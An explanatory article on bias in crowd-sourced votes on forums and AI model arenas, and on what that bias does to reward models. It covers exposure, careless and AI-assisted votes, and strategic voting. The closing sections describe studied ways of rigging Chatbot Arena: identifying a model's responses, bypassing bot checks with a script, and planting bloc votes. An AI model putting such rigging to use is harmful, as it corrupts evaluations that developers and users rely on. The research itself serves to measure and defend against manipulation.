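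Nieman Lab's *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013) reports that 52% of the links that became popular on Reddit had failed at least once before, when a different user posted them. Eric Gilbert, a researcher at Georgia Tech, looked into this in 2013 after his students complained that nobody noticed links they posted, but other users later succeeded with the same links.

*Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (2015) reports that Gilbert studied only a picture-sharing community, and extends the question to every post on Reddit in August 2014. About 52% of those posts ended with no more than the one point each post starts with. The match with Gilbert's percentage is a coincidence, since Gilbert counted links that eventually succeeded and the later analysis counted all posts. Many of the posts that gained no points may have deserved no votes, and readers had seen and disliked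 some of them.

Gilbert's links are better evidence of missed quality, because each later attracted votes when reposted. A better title or time of day could still explain the later success. Most reposts had new titles, but most also kept the majority of the original words, so Gilbert thought that any effect of the title would have to be subtle. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, replied that the site exists for readers, who lose little if a link becomes popular only on the third attempt. The early failures would do more harm to a reward model, because if a developer used these votes as labels, the same picture would appear in the data once as a failure and once as a success.

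Gilbert attributed the pattern to the underprovision of a public good. Somebody has to read new posts before anyone knows which are worth reading. Most are dull, so the people who read and vote on them lose some time, while everyone who arrives later benefits from their votes. Each reader does better by waiting for others to sort the page, so fewer people read new posts than would be best for readers as a group.

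With too little exploration, a site can stop showing the better of two answers. Suppose one answer pleases 60% of readers and the other pleases 70%. The site shows each answer to one reader, then displays only the leader from then on. The better answer loses if its reader dislikes it (probability 0.3) and the other answer's reader is pleased (0.6), so it is shut out with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

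In another 54% of cases, the two readers react alike and neither answer leads. If the site repeats the trial until one does, the worse answer ends up leading in 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 39%, of cases. The mistake then becomes permanent, because nobody sees the better answer to vote for it.

Showing each answer to 100 readers would reduce the chance of the worse one coming out ahead to about 6%. During this trial, 100 readers see the worse answer, and about ten of them are disappointed but would have liked the better one. If 10,000 people come later, showing them the worse answer disappoints about 1,000 of them in the same way. Readers as a whole gain much more from the trial than they lose, but those who take part in it get nothing in return.

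### How a site can persuade readers to explore

A site may be able to get people to rate new posts without paying them. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) shows how a platform can get self-interested people to explore by controlling what they know. In the paper's basic model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options. The platform observes the results and recommends an option to each person, who cannot see earlier results.

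In an example with made-up numbers, answer A's value is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 80 before anyone has read it, and answer B's anything from 0 to 100. A is worth 60 on average and B 50. One reading reveals an answer's value, which is the same for everyone.

1. Reader 1 chooses A, because its average is higher.
2. If the site publishes A's value, reader 2 will try B only when A turned out to be worth less than 50. This happens in a quarter of cases. In all others, nobody ever tries B, since every later reader faces the same choice.
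3. Suppose the site keeps the value secret and recommends B to reader 2 whenever A is worth less than 60. All that reader 2 can infer from the recommendation is that A lies between 40 and 60. Its average is then 50, the same as B's, so reader 2 has no reason to refuse. The site has doubled the chance that somebody tries B.
4. The site recommends B to reader 3 if reader 2 found it to be better than A. It also does so if nobody has tried B yet and A is worth between 60 and about 75. Reader 3 cannot tell these situations apart, and the expected gain when B is known to be better just covers the expected loss when it is untested.
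5. In all remaining cases, the site can send reader 4 to try B on the same principle.

Under this policy, one of the first four readers always tries B, whereas with open information nobody would in three cases out of four. But if A is worth 80, the reader who tests B loses 30 points on average. Later readers gain an average of 2 points each from the test, so the group benefits overall only if more than 15 of them follow.

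Kremer, Mansour and Perry proved that the best policy with two options has this form, in which thresholds on A's value determine who explores. The result depends on withholding information that a forum reveals when it displays its scores. A site that recommends posts without showing how others rated them comes closer to the model. Real readers also have different tastes, and one person's reaction reveals much less than a reading does in the example.

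### When contributors care about being seen

Kremer, Mansour and Perry take the options as given, but on a public platform people decide whether to write an answer and how much work to put into it. The prospect of an audience affects both decisions. Arpita Ghosh and Patrick Hummel analysed this problem in *Learning and Incentives in User-Generated Content* (2013).

They started from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between learning which machine pays best and playing the one that looks best so far. On a forum, each submission is a machine, showing it to a viewer is a play, and an upvote is a win. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, always shows the submission with the highest value of

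share of viewers who upvoted it + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of times the site has shown any submission and n the number of times it has shown this one. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. After 10,000 views in total, a submission that 700 of 1,000 viewers liked has an index of 0.70 + 0.14 = 0.84. One that 60 of 100 viewers liked has 0.60 + 0.43 = 1.03, so the site shows it next, although its record is worse.

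Ghosh and Hummel assumed that contributors want to be seen, that better submissions take more effort, and that contributors know how the algorithm works. The UCB algorithm then gives good incentives as long as the number of contributors grows slowly compared with the number of viewers, but not when the two grow in proportion. With 10,000 submissions and 10,000 viewers, the algorithm uses every view to show each submission once. Careful and careless submissions get the same attention, so contributors have no reason to make an effort.

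Ghosh and Hummel's remedy is to run the UCB algorithm on only a random subset of submissions, about as many as the square root of the number of viewers. In the example, the site would pick 100 of the 10,000 submissions and ignore the rest. Each contributor would have only a 1% chance of being picked, but a good submission that is picked can get thousands of views. They proved that under this rule, viewers' average satisfaction approaches the highest possible level as the audience grows.

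In the model, the site shows almost nobody's work, which does little harm because nearly everyone who submits has an incentive to submit something good. On a real forum, where ability varies and people also write for other reasons, discarding 99% of answers unseen would waste many of the best. The model also assumes that votes are honest and independent, which the experiments on herding contradict. It does support a sound objection to giving every new post an equal and very small amount of exposure, since that neither identifies the good posts nor rewards their writers.

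### Random order, hidden scores and reserved views

Burghardt and colleagues recommend that sites show new answers in a different random order to each reader and hide the scores at first. Sites would still count the votes and later use them to rank the answers. Each answer would appear in every position about equally often, so the effect of position would average out. In their experiment, workers saw either two answers or eight. The popularity of the two oldest answers, averaged over positions, was similar in both cases, with rank correlations of 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them.

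The drawback is that early readers have to find a good answer without help, and on a long page some will give up before they reach it. Reddit has offered part of this remedy since 2013 by letting moderators hide comment scores for a fixed period. Tausczik and Cupani studied this feature in 68 communities on software and data science in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*. Hiding scores limits herding but does not by itself give every comment the same number of readers.

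A site can also reserve views for new posts, for example by giving them one place in ten on its front page. This can help a few promising posts get noticed, but a site like Stack Overflow has too few views per post to measure the quality of every one. Estimating the share of readers who like a post to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 judgements. Stack Overflow received about 3,600 new questions a day during the experiment by Wachs and colleagues, and the untreated ones had only 75 views each after four weeks. Most viewers do not vote, so even all of a typical question's traffic would produce too few judgements.

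### Reweighting by the chance of being seen

If a site records how likely each visitor was to see an answer, an analyst can correct the votes afterwards. Each upvote counts for one divided by that chance:

estimated approval = (1 / N) × sum over all upvotes of (1 / e)

Here N is the number of visitors and e is the chance that a given visitor saw the answer. An upvote on an answer that only one visitor in ten sees counts as ten, because for every visitor who saw it, nine others who might also have upvoted it did not.

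Suppose 1,000 people visit a page. Answer A, at the top, has an 80% chance of being seen and gets 240 upvotes. Answer B, near the bottom, has a 10% chance and gets 50. Dividing each answer's upvotes by its chance of being seen gives 240 / 0.8 = 300 for A and 50 / 0.1 = 500 for B. The estimated approval is therefore 30% for A and 50% for B, which ranks B above A even though A got more upvotes.

Weighting corrects for this bias but adds noise. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points for A and 6.9 for B, because B's estimate relies on about 100 readers. A few careless votes on B would also count tenfold. Analysts often cap the largest weights to reduce this noise, but doing so brings back some of the original bias.

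Estimating e, the probability that a voter saw an answer, is usually the harder problem. The Stack Exchange records that Burghardt and colleagues used show the order of the votes and the day of each, but not which answers a voter had looked at. A site can estimate the effect of position by randomising the order for some visitors, but an outside researcher must rely on assumptions. The weights also do not correct for herding, because they account for who saw an answer but not for how the displayed score influenced their opinion. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes a method that corrects for position and herding together, which earlier models of forum votes could not do.

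### How Arena chooses which models to compare

An arena shows both responses side by side to the person who wrote the prompt, so neither can sink to the bottom of a page. Exposure is still uneven between AI models, because the operator decides which two models answer. Chiang and colleagues use this control to explore where a vote is most informative. They choose a pair of models with a probability proportional to

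s × (1/√n − 1/√(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on the pair so far and s is the estimated standard deviation of its results. The expression is the amount by which one more vote would shrink the uncertainty about the pair. If two pairs have the same s, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up as one with 1,000.

The site explores by showing visitors uncertain pairs of models, which they haven't chosen to test. They still get two answers to their own question, but they may see a weak or untried model when the site could have offered its two best.

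The leaderboard's correction for frequent pairs is also a form of inverse-exposure weighting:

total loss = sum over votes of (1 / P) × loss for that vote

P is the probability that the site chose that pair of models, and the loss for each vote is the Bradley-Terry loss. If the operator published P along with the votes, a developer could train a reward model with the same weights. The weights would balance the pairs of models but not the prompt subjects, which visitors choose. On compar:IA, visitors can also pick the models, and P is unknown for the votes where they do.

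The method also requires P to be above zero for every pair. Arena can guarantee this because it controls how pairs are sampled. A forum usually can't, and weighting can't recover readers' opinions of an answer they had no chance of seeing.

### What a reward model misses

The effect of an unseen answer on a reward model depends on how the developer builds the pairs. Under the Stack Exchange formula used by Askell and colleagues, an answer with no upvotes scores 0 and loses to any answer with at least one, so a good answer that nobody read enters the data as a bad one. Stanford's minimum score avoids this error by excluding comments that never received a vote, and the reward model learns nothing from them.

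Leaving out answers that went unseen purely by chance would only make the dataset smaller, but the damage is greater when the unseen answers have something in common. Suppose careful answers with tested code take hours to write and usually arrive after readers have left. The training data would then contain few comparisons in which such an answer beats a quick one, so the reward model's score for it would depend on other features, such as length or tone.

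Testing on held-out votes from the same forum would not reveal the problem, because the test also lacks the unseen answers. To detect it, a developer needs new judgements, for instance from annotators who compare a random sample of rarely viewed answers with the most popular answers to the same questions. Banerjee and colleagues estimate a cost of $1.30 per preference, so 1,000 comparisons would cost about $1,300.

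## Careless and arbitrary votes

Some votes would carry little information about quality even if every answer had the same number of readers. A careless vote is cast without effort and is close to a coin flip. An arbitrary vote is sincere, but there is no shared standard for the choice. For example, two visitors may each ask two models for a poem about autumn and read both poems carefully, then one may pick the funnier poem and the other the sadder one for equally good reasons.

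A reward model should give two poems about the same score if attentive readers split evenly over them, and that split is useful information for training. But when attentive readers would nearly always prefer one of two answers to a programming question, careless votes make the answers seem closer in quality than they are.

### Why the two are hard to tell apart

Careless and arbitrary votes both show up in the data as disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 63% agreement rate between annotators for Anthropic's helpfulness data. Two annotators who each choose response A with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 63% when p is about 0.755. The 63% rate could arise if every annotator was careful and tastes divide about three to one on a typical pair. It could also arise if attentive annotators always agree and 49% of the labels are coin flips, since 1 − 0.49/2 is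 also 0.755. The truth probably lies somewhere between, but we can't tell where from the agreement rate alone.

Showing people the same pair twice would help identify careless votes. Someone with a stable preference usually makes the same choice a week later, whereas someone who clicks at random repeats it only half the time. Arenas don't normally collect repeat votes.

### What random votes do to the scores

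Suppose attentive voters prefer A to B with probability p, and a share e of all votes are coin flips. A wins a share p of the attentive votes, which make up 1 − e of the total, and half of the random ones:

observed win rate = (1 − e) × p + e / 2

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, the observed rate is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77. The score gap, which is the logarithm of the odds, falls from 1.39 to 1.21.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

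observed win rate − 1/2 = (1 − e) × (p − 1/2)

If e, the share of votes cast at random, is the same for every pair of models, every win rate moves towards one half by the same proportion, and the favourite in each pair remains the favourite. If two models face the same opponent, the one with the higher win rate stays ahead. However, establishing a lead with the same confidence takes more votes, about 23% more when e = 0.1 (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23).

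Large gaps shrink the most. With one vote in ten random, the figures are:

| Attentive voters who prefer A | True score gap | Observed win rate | Observed score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 59% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 94% | 2.77 |

A can't be expected to win more than 95% of these votes, so the gap never exceeds 2.94, however bad B is. A reward model that fits such votes will therefore underestimate how much worse a terrible answer is than a good one.

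The formula assumes that careless voters favour neither response. This holds for visitors who always click the left-hand button, if the site assigns the sides at random, but not for visitors who skim both responses and pick the longer one.

### When carelessness is uneven

People probably read some answers less carefully than others, and this can change how models rank. Suppose attentive voters prefer model A to a reference model 75% of the time and model B to the same reference 70% of the time. A writes long answers, and 30% of the votes in its comparisons are random because people click before they finish reading. B's voters are all attentive. A's observed win rate is then 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.15 = 67.5%, which puts B ahead. Any share of random votes above 20% in A's comparisons would have the same effect.

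Carelessness can also depend on the prompt. Suppose model A wins 80% of attentive votes against model B on programming questions but only 30% on everyday ones, and each kind makes up half of the prompts. If all votes were attentive, A would win 55% overall. But checking code is hard work, so suppose 40% of the programming votes are random, while all the everyday votes are attentive. A's win rate on programming drops to 68% and its overall rate to 49%, so B leads. A reward model trained on these votes would still learn to score better code higher, but by a smaller margin than if all the votes were careful.

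### Simulated random votes on Arena

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated the effect of bad votes on a leaderboard. They used about 55,000 votes on 64 models, the largest dataset Arena had released at the time, and treated the recorded votes as true preferences. They then replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random labels, recalculated the ranking, and tracked three arbitrarily chosen models. In a second simulation, they gave the same shares of votes to the model they were tracking, as if its developer had cast them.

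| Model | Original rank | Rank with 1%, 5%, 10% random votes | Rank with 1%, 5%, 10% one-sided votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21, 20, 21 | 23, 21, 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39, 41, 34 | 36, 32, 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38, 38, 41 | 34, 34, 29 |

With 10% random votes, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third stayed where it was. Under the formula, evenly spread carelessness keeps the order the same when averaged over many votes, but the three models together appear in less than 10% of this dataset. When a model's neighbours in the ranking have almost the same score, a few changed results can move it several places. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which looks like chance.

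One-sided votes had a more consistent effect, and at 10% all three models had risen. At 1%, however, Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places. Votes in its favour could not have caused that, so changes of this size are probably noise in the simulation. Zhao and colleagues report a single outcome for each setting, without a range over repeated runs.

A developer has to recognise its own model's responses to cast one-sided votes on a site that hides the models' names. The researchers wrote a program that measures how often the next piece of a response is one the target model was likely to produce at that point. It identified at least 91% of the target's responses and rejected 87–90% of the others. In October 2024 they also used a script to submit 100 prompts and vote on the live site, and the bot checks did not stop it. They had the script vote "tie" every time to avoid contaminating the data.

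The simulation covers only three models, and nobody knows whether 10% is a realistic share of careless votes. Zhao and colleagues found no research on how ordinary arena visitors behave and say they cannot estimate the share. They measured only leaderboard ranks and did not train a reward model on the altered votes.

### Disagreement among careful annotators

To study arbitrary votes, the same researchers recruited four computer science undergraduates with a keen interest in language technology. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They compared four models' answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, and judged thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately.

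The students hardly agreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across the five aspects and four pairs of models, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 (the paper evidently prints the values multiplied by 100). Even when the pair was GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-4o, kappa was 0.20 on writing style and about zero on thesis.

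A platform that excluded voters for disagreeing with others might therefore have excluded these students. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which model is better. This method needs many votes from each person, and few arena visitors cast that many.

The study deliberately used questions without a right answer, so agreement would probably be higher on programming or arithmetic. The researchers do not regard arbitrary votes as noise. They argue that if most leading models answer everyday questions equally well, a leaderboard should reflect that. Such questions become a problem when they dominate the data and displace those on which the models differ.

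### Two votes out of 57,477

Random votes matter most when a ranking is close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, measured how close by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. The team, from MIT and IBM, used the same Arena dataset as the simulation above. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so their method works as follows:

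1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. For each vote, estimate how much its removal would change the score gap between two models.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead.
4. Fit the model again without them and check whether the order has changed.

The last step confirms every change the method reports, although the search can miss sets of votes that would also change the order.

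Removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) made the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swap places. In each of the two votes, a GPT-4 preview had lost to a far weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas. The researchers asked a newer model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's as clearly better both times. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the study's senior author, Tamara Broderick, says of such voters, "Maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention," but adds that nobody can know.

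Careless votes distort the scores more when the two models are unevenly matched. In the Bradley-Terry model, a vote's influence on the scores is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a strong model has a 95% chance of winning, a win has a weight of 0.05 and a loss has a weight of 0.95, or 19 times as much. A voter who chooses at random produces that loss half the time instead of 5% of the time.

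Removing two upsets can change the order only if the models are almost level. If a model has taken part in 5,000 votes and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, where p is its predicted chance of winning, removing one upset changes its score by roughly 0.95 / (5,000 × 0.2), or 0.00095, and removing two changes it by 0.0019. A change of 0.0019 reverses the order only if the leader's chance of beating the runner-up is below about 50.05%. The random error in each score would be around 0.03, so the two models were already effectively tied.

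Huang and colleagues confirmed that close rivals cause much of the fragility. After they took out every vote involving the runner-up, it took 38 further removals to change the leader. Without the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. They ran the same test on other datasets:

| Dataset | Who or what decided | Removals that change the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
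| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Expert annotators | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 questions designed to bring out differences between models in skills such as mathematics and reasoning. Its human judges were 58 experts, mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the questions for its greater stability. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also fairly stable with a language model as judge. MT-bench also compares only six models, so a near tie at the top is less likely. The basketball results are as fragile as the arena votes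 even though they contain no careless votes, so a fragile ranking is not by itself evidence of careless voting.

Removing randomly chosen votes has much less effect. The team removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader stayed the same in 77 of them. On the other datasets, the leader never changed. Careless votes are spread over many pairs, so random removal resembles them more closely than a search for the two most influential votes does. These results, too, concern leaderboards rather than reward models.

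### Contributors who let a language model judge

Some contributors use a chatbot to do the work. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task.

Newer studies find large differences between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys about drones and privacy with 250 paid participants in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted to using AI or who pasted in outside text in a suspicious pattern, such as after copying the survey's questions. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific, a platform geared towards academic research, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

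In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used five tests to look for AI agents that complete surveys on a person's behalf. Across seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. These tests may miss people who only get help from a chatbot, so the Mechanical Turk figure doesn't show that AI use there has declined.

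None of these studies measured votes. AI-assisted voting may be much rarer in arenas, where most visitors earn nothing by voting and consulting a third chatbot takes longer than clicking at random. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67.4% of the respondents flagged for AI-written answers got a multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 90.9% of the others, although every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some respondents used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention.

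Hiring annotators does not remove the problem. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reported that another contractor, who had trained models for several firms, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

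Copying a language model's choice distorts the data differently from clicking at random. If a share e of voters copy a model that picks A with probability q, then

observed win rate = (1 − e) × p + e × q

Random voters pick each answer half the time, but voters who copy a language model can consistently favor one. Suppose 60% of attentive voters prefer A, but the model picks B nine times out of ten. If a quarter of voters copy it, A's observed win rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 47.5%, and B comes out ahead. Collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the wrong result look more certain. It would not help much if the voters used different chatbots. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, point out that answers from different language models can be strongly correlated, for instance because the models learned from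 similar data.

The shared errors may also favour particular companies. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models trained on data from the judge or a closely related model. Voters who relied on one popular chatbot could therefore raise the scores of models related to it.

People who do look at the answers can also be influenced. In a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of showing people a language model's suggested labels. Annotators who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and chose labels closer to the model's.

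AI use is hard to detect in written answers and even harder to detect in votes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that of 44 researchers who had noticed AI use in their own crowdsourced data, only five used automated detectors. Those detectors analyse text, so they don't work on a vote with no written comment. An arena could record whether a visitor copied both answers before voting, possibly to have an AI compare them, but people also copy answers to use them.

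## Strategic voting

Unlike a careless voter, a strategic voter wants a particular result and votes to bring it about, even when that vote differs from their real preference. Strategic votes can take as much thought as honest ones, so attention checks alone will not catch them.

In the simplest case, an employee of an AI company recognises the company's model in an arena and votes for it even though the other answer is better. Less obviously, a voter can help a favourite model by voting falsely on comparisons that don't include it. This works because of how the Bradley-Terry model combines the votes of people who disagree.

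### Preference learning as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when a developer trains one reward model on votes from people with different preferences, its scores rank the options by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. In a Borda election, every voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. The equivalent in preference learning is an option's average chance of winning a vote against the others.

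One can see why from the Bradley-Terry loss. Training raises an option's score if the option wins more votes than the scores predict, and lowers it if the option wins fewer. The scores stop changing when, for every option a,

sum over b of (share of votes a wins against b) = sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

where b runs through all the other options. The right-hand side increases with a's own score, r_a. An option with a larger total of wins must therefore have a higher score, regardless of which opponents it beat.

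The proof makes four assumptions:

- There is no limit on the number of votes.
- Every pair of options comes up equally often.
- The reward model can give each option any score, independently of the others.
- The loss includes a small penalty on extreme scores. Without it, the score of an option that never wins would fall for ever.

Arenas come fairly close to these conditions. Their options are a fixed list of AI models, and the operator can reweight the votes to correct for pairs that come up too often. A reward model instead scores individual responses, and most prompts in its data have only two responses. It has to generalise from one prompt to the next, so the theorem is better read here as a tendency than as an exact result. In a small synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores agreed closely with the Borda count and differed from the voters' average benefit.

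The result of a vote can differ from what would benefit people most on average, which gives some people a reason to vote strategically. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. An honest vote does not show how much the voter cares, so a minority with a lot at stake may look for another way to influence the result.

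The paper also reports a test on real reward models, using Anthropic's HH data. Annotators had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both. This result doesn't require strategic voting, but it shows how much a reward model's scores can depend on the standards its annotators apply.

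### How a false vote can change the winner

Suppose 100 people vote on every pair of three answers. Sixty of them prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 prefer B to A and A to C. The 40 can make B win by pretending that they like A least:

| Comparison | Honest votes | Votes if the 40 rank A last |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
| A against C | 100 to 0 | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 100 to 0 |
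| **Total wins** | **A 160, B 140, C 0** | **A 120, B 140, C 40** |

B wins even though the only false votes are for C over A, a comparison that does not involve B. A still beats B by 60 to 40 when voters compare the two directly, but fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the strategic votes puts B's score about 0.3 above A's. The model would therefore predict that B gets 58% of the votes against A, although B received only 40%.

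Only 21 of the 40 have to take part, because A leads by 20 wins and loses one for each person who votes falsely. One person acting alone would not change who leads. The group also has to know that A is the rival to beat, which anyone can look up if the platform publishes its scores.

A's supporters can respond by ranking B last. The totals are then 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B. A wins again, but C finishes ahead of B, although all 100 voters think C is the worst answer. This does not matter to someone who only wants to know the winner, but a reward model trained on these votes would learn that C is better than B.

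### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers

Replacing the Borda count with a better rule would not remove every opportunity for strategic voting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when a rule picks one winner from voters' rankings, either one voter always decides the result or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting. The theorem applies when at least three options can win, voters may hold any ranking, and the rule does not involve chance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists it among the classic results on the limits of collective decisions. The paper also treats preference-based training as one of the places where developers now make such decisions, often without noticing.

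The theorem has several limits that matter for preference data:

- It does not apply to a choice between two options. Under majority rule, voting for the option you like less can only hurt you. If a vote affected nothing except the two responses on the screen, honesty would be the best policy. But an arena uses the vote to rank AI models, and a reward model uses it to score other responses.
- It assumes that voters may have any preferences at all. Suppose people are choosing how long answers should be, and everyone prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. If the rule picks the median of the ideals they report, nobody can gain by lying.
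- It does not cover lotteries or payments. If a platform draws one voter at random and adopts that person's choice, every voter should answer honestly, though few would want to train a chatbot this way.
- It concerns a single winner, whereas a reward model gives every response a score. The gap is smaller than it looks, because reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring responses.

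The theorem also does not establish how often such opportunities arise, how much a voter can gain from them, or whether real voters know enough to use them. A platform can therefore still make misreporting difficult or unrewarding, for instance with aggregation rules that limit each contributor's influence.

### A bloc compared with random voters

A group that always votes the same way does far more damage than the same number of careless voters. Suppose 55% of honest voters prefer A to B, and one vote in ten is not honest. If those votes are random, A's win rate falls to 0.545, by the formula for careless votes. If they all come from a bloc that supports B, none of them go to A:

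0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495

Random votes narrow A's lead slightly, whereas the bloc puts B in front. In general, a bloc reverses the result when its share of the votes exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the share of honest voters who prefer A:

| Honest voters who prefer A | A's win rate with 10% random votes | A's win rate with a 10% bloc for B | Bloc needed for a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.9% | 45.9% | 2.0% |
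| 55% | 54.5% | 49.5% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 59.0% | 54.0% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 77.0% | 72.0% | 37.5% |

A small bloc can decide a close contest, but reversing a clear preference takes more than a third of all votes. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, one-sided votes also had a more consistent effect than random ones.

More traffic helps only if the bloc does not grow in proportion to it. If the bloc keeps its 10% share, 100,000 votes on the pair would put B ahead by about three standard errors, which would look like solid evidence. If the bloc is limited to 1,000 of those votes, its share falls to 1% and A's win rate recovers to about 54.5%.

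### Simulated campaigns on Arena's past votes

On a leaderboard with many models, a bloc that votes only when its favourite appears wastes most of its time. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Arena had over 190 models at the time, so a given model appeared in only about 1% of new comparisons. But the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so votes on other pairs also affect the favourite. They can lower the score of a rival just above it, or raise the score of a model that the favourite has often beaten, which makes those past wins count for more.

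Min and colleagues tested this on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They added 20,000 strategic votes, or 1.2% of the total. Manipulating only the comparisons that included the favoured model raised that model by an average of 4 places, while using every comparison raised it by about 10. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Phi-3-small gained 15 places through strategic voting, compared with a single place after about 27,000 ordinary votes.

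These averages assume that the attacker knows which models are answering, that all models come up equally often, and that nobody else votes in the meantime. The team then relaxed the assumptions one at a time:

| Condition | Places gained using only the favourite's comparisons | Places gained using every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker cannot identify the models in half of the comparisons | 0 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
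| The favourite never comes up | −3 to 0 | 5 to 6 |
| Other people cast 100,000 votes | 2 to 4 | 8 to 10 |

The ranges cover different versions of each campaign. Even when the favourite never appeared in a comparison, it gained at least five places through votes on other models. An operator who suspects a campaign for a particular model therefore could not stop it just by withdrawing that model from comparisons. A smaller test dropped all three assumptions at once, using 25 models and about 23,000 votes on English prompts. Voting on every comparison then raised the favourite by an average of about 3 or 5 places, depending on the version.

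The researchers also tried discarding every vote against a model that past results gave more than a 70% chance of winning. The model that strategic voters were promoting still rose by 6 or 7 places. This filter also discards honest votes from people who got a poor answer from a strong model.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, ran similar simulations on a smaller dataset, with about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They derived their attacks from known weaknesses of the Borda count. Besides voting, they examined manipulation through the choice of prompts and through the submission of extra models. For voting, they compared a method that recalculates the leaderboard before every vote with a much cheaper rule of thumb. Both could add up to 10,000 votes, or about 10% of the total:

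| Result | Recalculating before each vote | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 20 places | 15 places |
| Models that rose more than ten places | 23 | 21 |
| Models that could reach the top five | 8 | 15 |

Moving a model up two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. With the more expensive method, every model below second place could rise at least one place. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more comparisons.

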